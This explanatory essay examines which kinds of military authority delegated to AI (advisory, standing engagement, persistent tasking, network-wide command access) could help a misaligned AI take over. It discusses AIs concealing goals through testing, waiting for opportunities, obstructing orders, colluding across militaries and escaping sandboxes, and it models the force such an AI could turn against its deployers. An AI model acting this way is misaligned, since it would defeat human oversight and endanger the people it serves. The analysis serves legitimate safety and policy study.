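# Which kinds of delegated military authority would matter for an AI takeover

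## AI takeover and the four kinds of military authority

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future against human will. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Armed forces are relevant because they hold organised means of violence and have begun to delegate parts of their work to AI systems. The work they delegate varies widely. Answering a staff officer's question about fuel is very different from moving forty drones around for a month, and both differ from having the power to rewrite a whole brigade's orders.

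### Misalignment and takeover

A misaligned system need not be conscious or hate anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the contrary belief a common misconception, since developers train AI systems towards complex strategic behaviour whether or not anything in them resembles conscious planning. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers who worry about takeover reserve the word "misaligned" for a system that optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. They expect such a system, if capable enough, to hide its true objective until people can no longer interfere. Good behaviour on small tasks would then be weak evidence of how the system would behave with large powers.

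According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may disempower the people who try to control them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) summarise three forms of disempowerment from the work of Adam Bales: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. *AI could defeat all of us combined* reserves "defeat" for an outcome in which everyone is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Weapons bear most directly on defeat and domination, while disenfranchisement could come about through markets and politics without violence.

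People still disagree about how likely any of this is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who thought extreme confidence was hard to justify in either direction.

Several other disasters resemble a takeover but differ in who holds control afterwards. An accident can kill people without any machine pursuing a goal. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) recounts how steering control had passed inadvertently from one station to another, and how the touch-screen system's design made the crew's errors more likely. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say it is always relative to somebody and to a level. By that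 definition, the crew lost control of the ship for some minutes while the Navy kept control of its fleet.

In an unintended escalation, governments end up in a larger conflict than they meant to fight. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Commanders judge the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision, so errors feed back unnoticed and the risk of escalation grows. The result could be terrible, but the governments on both sides would still command their forces and could still make peace.

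A human coup that uses AI leaves people in charge, though the wrong ones, whereas in an AI takeover no human faction has the final say, even if one of them helped the AI while thinking its own side was winning. Coups can succeed without AI, as when the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats that coup as a precedent for how fast an established order can lose control to an organised force, and how hard the loss is to reverse. AI could make such a plot easier. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "secretly loyal" systems that pretend to serve the law while they advance the interests of a small group. Alignment would not solve this problem, because such systems do what somebody wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully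 aligned AI pursues human goals, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power.

### Command, control and AI agents

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Department of Defense definition of command and control as the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The paper distinguishes command, which sets the intent and initial conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions as the situation changes. For example, a colonel exercises command when she orders a battalion to hold a bridge until Friday and forbids it to fire across the border, and control when she shifts a company to the other bank because the enemy has appeared upstream. With this distinction, an analyst can say that software has taken over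 one of these functions without first settling whether doctrine allows it.

Many Western armies already leave much of the control to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this philosophy, called mission command, which NATO has adopted across the alliance. The commander states the purpose, the method, the end state and the acceptable risk, and subordinates use their own initiative within those bounds. The arrangement rests on mutual trust, which Australian doctrine ties to competence at the assigned task. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer both yes and no, depending on context. Even so, an officer who gives software a goal and lets it work out the details may feel that she is doing what she was trained to do with a good lieutenant.

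The software in question is an AI agent. Richard and colleagues say a system shows agency when it pursues an assigned goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a person relaying each action, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) describes how engineers build an agent by giving a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a memory and tools such as databases, sensors or the ability to run code. The model reads the situation, plans some steps, uses a tool, checks the result and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal. In Davidovic's example, a commander says that one of several trucks may carry a hostage and asks which. The agent compares the camera feeds, picks out a trace of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasons. If its confidence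 is too low, it can turn another sensor on the trucks without going back to the operator.

An agent may also direct other machines. An orchestrator is software that turns a commander's goal into tasks for many agents or platforms (vehicles, drones, ships or launchers that carry sensors or weapons). The United States is buying both agents and orchestrators. Davidovic reports a January 2026 strategy that calls for agents in battle management, and a $100 million prize for orchestrators that take orders in plain language. Richard and colleagues report that the country launched Agent Network in June to present commanders with options.

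### What the loop terms leave out

Public debate about military AI mostly describes human oversight in terms of a "loop", or decision cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the US definitions of three arrangements under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

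The distinctions between a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop are not firm. DiNapoli describes a fighter pilot who "calls plays" for uncrewed wingmen. The pilot could count as in the loop or on it, depending on how the loop is drawn, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, would count a human who only gives the initial order as out of it. The terms also don't require the human to understand what the system is doing. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds after an operator certifies the target, but the operator has so little time that some critics consider him out of the loop.

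The terms have a worse gap when the question is takeover. They describe one person's role in one decision, but not how many platforms that person supervises or for how long. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* sets out a range from a formation in which a human pilots each robot to a self-organised collective, and "on the loop" could describe a supervisor almost anywhere along it. An operator who watches one gun for a night has the same label as an operator who watches forty drones for a month, though the second will never look at most of what happens. Richard and colleagues review research on supervision which found that oversight gets worse when one person must monitor several vehicles under time pressure, and that the time available is among the best predictors of whether an operator can step in successfully.

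Describing a person as "on the loop" also assumes that they can stop the machine. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* disputes this, arguing that once a system is active, being on the loop will almost certainly not by itself enable anyone to pause, question and stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) asks who has the authority to interrupt an AI agent, on what triggers and through what sequence. The label "on the loop" specifies none of this, so a commander cannot tell from it whether she could withdraw a permission in time.

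### One drone unit under four kinds of authority

A system can be autonomous in some functions without being autonomous as a whole. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, therefore recommend asking which functions run by themselves, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. Military AI can have four kinds of authority, which differ in what the AI may do, to how many platforms, and for how long. An invented unit of forty drones, of which twelve carry weapons and the rest only cameras, can illustrate them. A captain commands the unit with a handful of operators and must guard two bridges on a river.

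In *advisory use*, the AI responds only when asked, one request at a time, and a person decides and acts. For example, a captain asks which drones have enough battery to watch the eastern bridge until midnight. The AI lists five, she picks two, and an operator sends them. Later, an operator asks whether a shape on the screen is a tank or a tractor, and the AI gives its opinion. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) gives design rules that fit this kind of use: a model's output must not be able to trigger force directly, and staff must be able to reject it without disrupting the rest of their work.

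*Standing engagement authority* is a commander's advance permission to attack targets of a stated kind in a stated place and time without asking again. One evening the captain permits the twelve armed drones to attack armoured vehicles on a four-kilometre strip of the far bank until five in the morning. The software on each drone chooses which vehicle to attack and when, but she can call the drones off while the radio link holds. US policy calls for similar limits in the weapon itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further input from an operator. The captain's permission covers only attacks, so the armed drones cannot redirect the camera drones or extend their own hours. They also don't need a language model to carry out the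 attacks. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, inside an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service 2026).

In *persistent tasking*, one AI system continuously directs many platforms, assigning and reassigning their missions. The captain now types in a goal, which is to watch both bridges and keep armour off them for the next three weeks. An orchestrator sends drones out, calls them back to charge, fills gaps after losses and shifts cover between the bridges as the situation changes. The captain reads summaries, amends the goal and sometimes overrules an assignment. An operator may still have to approve every shot. The captain still commands, because she sets the intent, but the software now does the controlling. Richard and colleagues warn that decision rights can pass to a system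 in this way by default, without any officer having chosen it. They also note that the system is hard to check, because a change of priorities based on fresh intelligence looks the same from outside as one based on a misreading of the commander's intent.

*Network-wide command access* is the ability to read, issue, alter or block orders and software across many units. Suppose the brigade above the captain installs an AI system to run its message traffic and distribute software updates. The system may never give a drone a mission, but it carries the captain's orders to her drones, the brigade commander's orders to her, and the reports they both rely on. Hepworth and colleagues call the command and control system the "connective tissue" between humans and robots, and in this example the AI is part of that system. People still write the orders, but the AI determines whether they arrive as written.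 The definition refers to ability because a system's access (what it can do) may exceed its authority (what its orders permit).

### An adviser nobody refuses and a planner that cannot shoot

Suppose the captain formally makes the decisions but has approved each of her adviser's last 300 suggestions. Richard and colleagues argue that when staff approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They concede that the approval rate is hard to interpret, because it rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They want armed forces to measure rejections and record the reasons for them. Annett and Giordano describe how an AI system that ranks and filters the options a person sees narrows her judgment before she begins to exercise it.

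What she asked for and how the answers connect help distinguish advisory use from persistent tasking. If she asked 300 separate questions, had time to examine each answer, and the adviser carried no plan from one to the next, this is still advisory use, though she may have judged the answers less carefully. If suggestions arrive unasked, build on one another, and keep forty drones moving faster than she can review each suggestion, this is persistent tasking, because the AI is assigning the missions and her approval only delays them briefly. Unlike under full persistent tasking, she can still stop new missions by withholding approval, but she has to notice a reason to do so.

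A planner that assigns drones but cannot release weapons still belongs under persistent tasking, although it looks safer because an operator must select every target. It may well fall outside Directive 3000.09, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. Richard and colleagues describe an AI system that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the same category, and neither involves firing a weapon, but the second leaves the attacking force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

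The captain's planner has the same kind of power on a smaller scale. It could leave the western bridge unwatched, or have all twelve armed drones charging when the tanks arrive. It could not make a drone fire, since the operators control that, but they can strike only what the planner has put within reach. A planner that draws up tonight's roster on request and leaves the staff to send the drones is still an adviser. Its role becomes persistent tasking when it sends the drones itself and keeps reassigning them without a new request.

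## When authority over weapons becomes leverage for a takeover

Forty drones could not overthrow a government, whatever software directed them, but an army that made the same arrangements for thousands of drones might face a greater danger. In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Khursheed and Turner argue that a misaligned AI would need less ability of its own to take over if armed forces had already given it control of weapons. Those weapons would have to give the AI leverage, meaning force or obstruction that it could use against its deployers' wishes before they could stop it.

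### The lowered-threshold argument

Khursheed and Turner argue from the premises that a takeover needs physical force and that armed forces are handing some of their force to AI systems. While soldiers still obey their government, they can cut the power to a data centre or retake a building, so an AI that wants lasting control has to defeat or deter them. An AI that starts with no weapons must invent, buy, steal or build them before anyone notices, which takes a great deal of skill. An AI that already directs weapons can skip that work, so Khursheed and Turner conclude that a less capable AI could succeed.

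The conclusion also assumes that the AI could turn the weapons on the people who granted them. Permission to attack tanks across a river, for example, would not obviously help the AI against its own side's defence ministry.

Earlier arguments about AI takeover mostly didn't assume that humans had given AI systems control of weapons. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict how power would help. Humans came to dominate the planet by thinking and cooperating, and Carlsmith worries that such systems could overtake humans in the same way, without first being given an army.

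In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that even AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through numbers, if they came to rival it in population and resources. These systems also begin without weapons. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

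Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes four ways human plotters could stage a coup with military AI. Three of them require fully autonomous weapons to be already in service across the military. A leader could have the systems built to obey him personally, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack them. The fourth way, which doesn't depend on weapons already in service, is for someone with exclusive access to very advanced AI to secretly build a new force from scratch. Forethought adds that the plotters would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

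If a misaligned AI takes the place of the human plotter, the result is close to what Khursheed and Turner describe. The coup report includes a version in which an AI that has concealed its goals helps a person seize power, then later takes power for itself. But the report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, far beyond what existed when it was written. It therefore supports the claim that a fraction of a force might be enough, but gives much less support to the claim that a less capable AI could use that fraction.

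### Whether a takeover needs force

Force is only one way to overcome an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, lists three approaches that an AI could combine: taking control of existing weapons, manufacturing its own, and convincing the armed forces not to fight. The third includes using threats, extortion or persuasion to get leaders to order their troops to stand down. People might also hand control to AI systems because it was convenient. The title of MIRI's essay on critical infrastructure, *Takeover Not Required*, seems to allude to this possibility. Either way, an AI might gain a great deal of power without using weapons.

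The first premise is more plausible as a claim about keeping power. If an AI tricks a president into standing the army down, the president can discover the trick and order the army back out. People who come to regret relying on an AI can switch it off, at some loss, unless someone stops them by force. To make a takeover last, the AI therefore needs a way to deal with an army that later turns against it. It could have weapons, or it could make itself so necessary that switching it off would be ruinous. Because such dependence can partly substitute for force, the premise is too strong as it stands, though weapons would still make an AI's position much safer.

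An AI that could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons could deter everyone else. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers it unlikely that a takeover would start this way, because nuclear forces are very averse to risk and fear hacking. The essay notes that an AI that had already taken over a country would gain access to its nuclear weapons. On this view, the takeover would have to start with conventional forces or politics.

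### How much force armies are handing over

Senior officers say openly that they want autonomous weapons. Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called them a "key and essential part of everything we do" from now on. He also said the military needs command networks and machine learning models it can trust while an enemy is attacking them. The Pentagon's prize for orchestrators also suggests that it wants autonomous weapons.

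Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, thinks we can learn little from such plans about what the military has today. It has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and tens of thousands of tactical vehicles. Most of this equipment is locked up, needs people to operate it and has no connection to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

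He also doubts that this will change quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. These examples show that militaries can be slow to retire old equipment, but an army can keep every tank it owns and still buy thousands of drones. The old equipment matters for a takeover because people would still have it and could use it to resist.

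The delay depends partly on procedures that governments could change. Steckler cites a study of barriers to AI in the US military by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which recommends investing in small, specialised firms and quickly discarding failures to speed up production. Carnegie also recommends modernising testing and oversight while keeping them in place, and warns against carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems. A government in a hurry could adopt the advice on speed and ignore the advice on testing. Forethought expects competition between militaries to create this pressure, especially if AI research itself produces new weapons quickly.

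The kind of AI in the weapons also matters. The drones that Steckler describes are mostly flown by pilots, and their AI is narrow, doing one job such as following a target. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says the Pentagon has kept large language models out of autonomous weapons partly because they are poorly suited to the work. This is a strong reason to doubt that individual drones would plot against their owners, since a program that recognises camouflaged tanks has no goal of governing a country.

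Even if language models are kept out of the warhead, a general-purpose model could still run in an orchestrator, the planning software that assigns the drones. Steckler's point about the internet also works better against an intruder than against an AI that the army connects to its own equipment. On present evidence, armed forces have given AI systems rather little force that a misaligned planner could use, but they are buying equipment that would let them give more. The second premise therefore describes a trend, and its speed is uncertain.

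### What a less capable AI could do with the weapons

An extremely capable AI might not need the army's drones. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, a company whose AI has automated nearly all its work orders its robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, and its chief executive declares himself head of state. An AI with those abilities and goals of its own could do the same. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, in which humans cannot prevent an AI from doing as it wishes. Limits on military authority would do little to stop an AI in that position, since it could make weapons nobody had authorised.

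Khursheed and Turner's argument concerns systems below that level. Forethought points out that building a secret army today takes many people a long time, which makes it hard to hide. An AI that could conceal its aims and plan a campaign but not run a secret arms industry would gain a lot from weapons that others had already built and fuelled. Authority granted to AI systems matters most while they are in this middle range.

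That period could be short. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous gap in capability. AI systems might then pass through the range where delegation makes a difference before a slow-moving army had delegated much, and the lowered threshold would hardly have mattered. If progress is more gradual, armies could spend ten years delegating while AI systems stay in that range. A reader who expects both very fast AI progress and very slow military procurement has reason to worry less about this argument and more about the ones by Carlsmith and Karnofsky.

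An AI would also need a minimum level of capability to use granted weapons in a takeover. It would have to hide its intentions through months of testing, judge when its opponents were weak, coordinate many units and plan for what came afterward. An AI that could do all of this might not count as "less capable". But the army would already have equipped it for coordination. An orchestrator tracks the drones' locations and charge and can send fifty of them to one place, because the army bought it for that purpose. The AI would still need its own capacity for concealment and political judgment.

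Machines may also coordinate at a scale that people cannot. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that one commander could not give orders directly to each of 10,000 soldiers, which is why armies divide themselves into battalions and smaller units. He suggested that a swarm of robots might be able to play football with 100 players a side and 50 balls, which would need a completely different form of organisation. Armies use small units because human attention is limited, but the units also mean that a general needs many officers to cooperate. An orchestrator that made the units unnecessary could also remove the safeguard of needing those officers.

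An AI that is able to attempt a takeover may still choose not to. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI's choice becomes much more complicated. Suppose that an AI planner's only route to power is to use a few hundred drones, and that this is unlikely to work. If it tries and fails, its owners will probably shut it down or retrain it. If it behaves well for another five years, it may get more drones or a better opportunity. It might also get most of what it wants by continuing to cooperate. Giving an AI control of weapons makes an attempt more attractive by raising its chance of success, but a rational AI with a ten per cent chance could well decide to wait.

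### Other forces, other AIs and supplies

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so a few battalions are sometimes enough to seize power. They succeed partly because the rest of the army stays in barracks. Officers who expect the plotters to win have little reason to die opposing them, and they can hope to keep their posts under a new government made up of people they know. But an AI that openly attacked its own side could not count on such restraint. Generals who would tolerate a rival general might unite against a machine, and foreign governments might help them.

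If an AI hid its role and its drones appeared to be acting for a human faction, other units might hesitate, as they have in past coups. Jamming or falsifying those units' orders would also delay them. The historical record is therefore a fairly good guide to a takeover behind a human front, but a poor guide to an open revolt of machines.

Other AI systems might help humans resist a takeover. If rival companies and countries each had capable systems, a misaligned one would face opponents that could detect its plans and fight as fast as it could. Cotra doubts that this defence would be dependable. She expects every country's military would eventually rely entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, so several could be misaligned at once. The systems running the American and Chinese militaries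 might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*.

Misaligned AIs would have difficulty cooperating, because they would have to find one another, communicate without their owners noticing, and trust promises that no court would enforce. Any one that preferred a deal with humans could reveal the others. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that countries have different systems of government, so a method that worked in one might fail in the next, and that the pause after the first takeover would give other AIs time to act. Neither side of this dispute has much evidence beyond scenarios. When deciding what one AI may control, it seems safer not to rely on help from other AIs, though such help is possible.

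Even a successful attack would leave an AI with a supply problem. Drones need batteries, munitions and spare parts, and data centres need electricity and replacement chips. People now do nearly all the work of supplying these. The drones Steckler describes cannot take off without people, since someone must switch on the small ones by hand and crews must load the larger ones onto catapults. If an AI killed or alienated these people too early, its drones would soon be unable to fly. Automating the necessary mines, factories and repair shops would probably take months or years, which would give people time to organise.

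Human rulers have the same problem, and they solve it by making people work for them. Forethought notes that even dictators depend on others for soldiers, administration and economic output. An AI with enough force to threaten a city could demand that the power station keep running, or it could pay the staff and let them believe the government was still in charge. The need for upkeep makes an early drone strike a poor way to complete a takeover, but an AI might still begin one that way.

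Steckler argues more broadly that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but the chance of overcoming all of them is low. If a takeover needed five independent steps and each had an even chance, the whole plan would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, because an army that trusts an AI to assign its drones will be more willing to let it schedule their maintenance and manage their communications. An AI could also mix Steckler's three alternative approaches, so failure in one need not end the attempt. The chance of success is therefore higher than simple multiplication suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

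He concludes that advocates should concentrate on the nearer dangers of poorly controlled military AI, and he thinks many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of takeover. That seems right for remedies such as a reliable way to stop a weapon. Concentrating on nearer dangers works less well for a planner that does its daily job perfectly, because the planner may pose no nearer danger that would draw attention to it.

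### Authority and access

So far, "handing over force" has covered both what the AI is allowed to do and what it is able to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, separates the two. It distinguishes three things that people can set without changing the model itself: the deployment context (where and for what purpose people use the system), its affordances (its means of acting on the world, such as tools, network connections and credentials), and its permissions (what its operators allow it to do with those means). Affordances correspond to access, and permissions correspond to authority.

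The same model can pose very different risks as these settings change. Suppose a brigade uses a model to schedule drone flights, first in a training exercise with dummy munitions and then at the front with live ones. The change in context makes every mistake more serious, although the model has no new powers. Later, a technician who is tired of copying schedules by hand gives the model an account that can send missions straight to the drones. Orders still require an officer to approve each schedule, so the model's authority hasn't changed, but its access now includes flying the drones.

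An AI's access can also be narrower than its authority. A general may authorise an AI orchestrator to direct every drone in a division, but if half of the units use radios that cannot receive its messages, it can direct only the drones in the other half.

What an AI can access is a more direct measure of its leverage than what it is permitted to do. A rule by itself offers little protection against a misaligned AI, and in recent incidents AI systems have done things that nobody had permitted. Steckler is sceptical about takeover but thinks it warrants serious concern that AI agents have escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and probed government websites. Forethought similarly says that a machine's capability matters more than its intended function. It would put general-purpose robots under guardrails like those for weapons if someone could quickly turn a group of them into a fighting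 force.

Authority still matters because armies usually give a system the connections its permitted job requires, so wider authority tends to bring wider access. Authority also makes misuse harder to recognize. If an adviser with no right to move drones moves thirty of them, an operator who notices will know something is wrong. The same move by an orchestrator would look routine, and the operator might spend twenty minutes working out whether there was a good reason for it.

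An AI system's access is often harder to correct later than its permissions. A commander can withdraw a permission with an order, but removing a data link that other systems rely on may take a new contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

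### Six questions about any delegation

An example with larger numbers makes it easier to compare kinds of authority. An imaginary army has 2,000 armed drones in 20 units of 100. Each drone carries one shot and needs five minutes to make an attack. If the drones begin to act against orders, people need 30 minutes to cut them off. Whether an AI connected to this army has leverage depends on the answers to six questions:

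1. Who initiates an action?
2. How many platforms can the AI direct?
3. Which targets can they attack?
4. For how long does the arrangement last?
5. Who can stop it, and how quickly?
6. Who must refuel and rearm the platforms?

If a drone moves only after a person reads the AI's answer and decides to act on it, the AI has to wait for that person and then mislead them. It may manage this once or twice, but to misuse 2,000 drones it would have to mislead many people at about the same time. An AI that can launch an action itself doesn't face this obstacle. A person who must approve each action but approves everything is an obstacle only if an unusual order would make them pause.

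The number of platforms that matters is the number one AI can command, which may differ from the number the army owns. If 2,000 drones are split evenly among 20 units, and each unit has its own planner with no link to the others, a single planner can command 100 drones. One orchestrator for the whole force can command all 2,000. To guard against human plotters, Forethought proposes dividing autonomous weapons into small groups that report to different officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. Both limits would also restrain an AI, as long as it cannot forge the approvals. However, separate planners that run on copies of one model could all fail together.

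The targets an AI is able to attack matter more than the targets it is permitted to attack. A commander may forbid attacks on friendly vehicles, but a misaligned AI can ignore the ban if it exists only as an instruction. A limit in the drone's own software, such as one that prevents arming outside certain coordinates, holds until someone changes that software. Forethought tentatively suggests a strict rule that fully autonomous weapons may operate only abroad, or at home against invaders and hostile AI systems. This rule would directly affect whether an army's weapons could threaten its own government, though Forethought also warns that it could have dangerous exceptions. A drone also could not apply the rule at home if it cannot tell an invader's truck from a domestic one.

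The longer an AI's permission lasts, the more freedom it has to choose when to act. With a permission that lasts one night, it has to act under whatever conditions exist that night. Over three months it can learn the operators' habits, gradually move drones to useful places and wait for a week when the reserves are elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, with fully autonomous engagement as an exception tailored to a particular mission. An exception that ends with its mission also gives officers an occasion to consider whether they want another one.

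The time needed to stop a system runs from its first act against orders, and it includes noticing the act, understanding it, finding someone authorized to intervene and getting the command through. A stop button helps only with the last step. If the command passes through the AI orchestrator, the AI could fail to pass it on. Forethought recommends a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control, so that stopping the system does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

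Refuelling and rearming determine whether the AI can attack again. If crews must unpack, switch on and load single-use drones, they can refuse before each flight. A drone that returns to an automatic charging station can fly again without anyone's help, but someone must rearm it when it runs out of munitions. Supplies also affect the first attack, since 1,800 drones in crates are no use to an AI that can launch only the 200 already on rails.

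A single constraint can be enough to deny an AI leverage through weapons. An AI with direct access to 2,000 drones has no leverage through them while they all sit unpowered in a warehouse. A drone that will arm only over a distant stretch of sea can't threaten the ministry, however long its permission lasts.

### A rough model of usable force

Some of these answers can go into a formula. The one below is an illustration devised for this text and does not come from any military study:

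F = N × a × min(m, T/τ)

F is the number of attacks that the platforms make against the wishes of the people who deployed them. N is the number of platforms the AI can send orders to, and a is the share of them that act on an unsanctioned order. Each platform carries m shots, humans cut the platforms off after T minutes, and one attack takes τ minutes. The formula uses min(m, T/τ), the smaller of m and T/τ, because a platform stops attacking when it runs out of shots or time.

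In the example, N is 2,000, m is 1, T is 30 and τ is 5. Each drone has time for six attacks but carries only one shot, so the smaller number is 1. If every drone obeys the unsanctioned order, a is 1 and F is 2,000. If alert crews or safeguards inside the drones stop three quarters of them, a falls to 0.25 and F to 500. The following table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Case | Attacks per acting drone | F if all drones act | F if a quarter act |
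|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The example as given | 1 | 2,000 | 500 |
| The AI can reach only one unit of 100 | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Crews have made only 200 drones ready | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Each drone carries four shots | 4 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Each drone carries ten shots | 6 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Humans cut the drones off after two minutes | 0.4 | 800 | 200 |

A faster cut-off does not always help. If the army halves its response time from 30 minutes to 15, F falls from 12,000 to 6,000 for drones with ten shots but stays at 2,000 for single-shot drones, because they have all attacked within the first five minutes. A 15-minute off-switch is therefore reasonable protection against a reusable gun but not against a single-use drone already in range. With single-use drones, the army gains more by keeping N small.

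The value of F for the two-minute cut-off assumes that the drones start their attacks at different times, so that about 40 per cent have finished after two minutes. If they all started together and each needed the full five minutes, the cut-off would stop every attack and F would be zero.

F means little unless it is compared with R, which represents the forces that still obey humans. R can be measured in the same unit as F, as the number of attacks needed to stop those forces from intervening. Suppose the forces close enough to respond have 300 vehicles and aircraft, and disabling each one takes two attacks, so R is 600. If all 2,000 drones are within reach, F exceeds R if more than 30 per cent of them act on the order. If only one unit of 100 is within reach, F can never exceed 100, so the AI could do terrible damage but could not hold off the response.

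The comparison also helps show where Forethought and Steckler disagree. Steckler's inventory of the US military includes tens of thousands of tactical vehicles. Even 20,000 of them, at two attacks each, would put R at 40,000, twenty times what the example's drones could deliver. However, forces that are on another continent or never receive an order do not count towards R on the first day, and a coup depends on keeping most of an army out of the fight. The lowered-threshold argument therefore looks weak to someone who thinks the whole military would have to be beaten, but stronger to someone who counts only the troops that could arrive in time.

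The model counts attacks but not whether they hit, so it leaves out air defences, jamming and bad weather. It uses a simple proportion for a, although drones that share software may all obey the order or all ignore it. It covers only one day, so it excludes any fresh munitions or captured equipment the AI might use later, and it ignores how surprised people would be when their own drones attacked them. F could exceed R without a takeover, since the AI would still have to govern, supply itself and deal with other countries. The formula also misses obstruction. If an AI fired nothing but kept orders from reaching loyal forces, F would be zero, but R, the force people could actually use, would still shrink.

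## Advisory use, one task at a time

An adviser cannot send an order to any platform, so N and F in the formula are both zero, however many staffs consult it. It has to work through people, who can refuse its advice. How often they would refuse depends on their habits, the time they have, and how much they know from sources other than the AI.

### From a drone's camera to a strike

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. A licence signed in October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

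*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pieces together how Maven works from Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and press reports. Suppose a surveillance drone films a rocket launcher beside a warehouse. The video enters Maven along with satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. (The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.) A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. The software also gives the detection a confidence score, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

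Next, a user selects the launcher as a target. A second algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, and either orders the strike or asks a superior for approval. Afterwards the user can check what the strike did by watching the sensor feeds on the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

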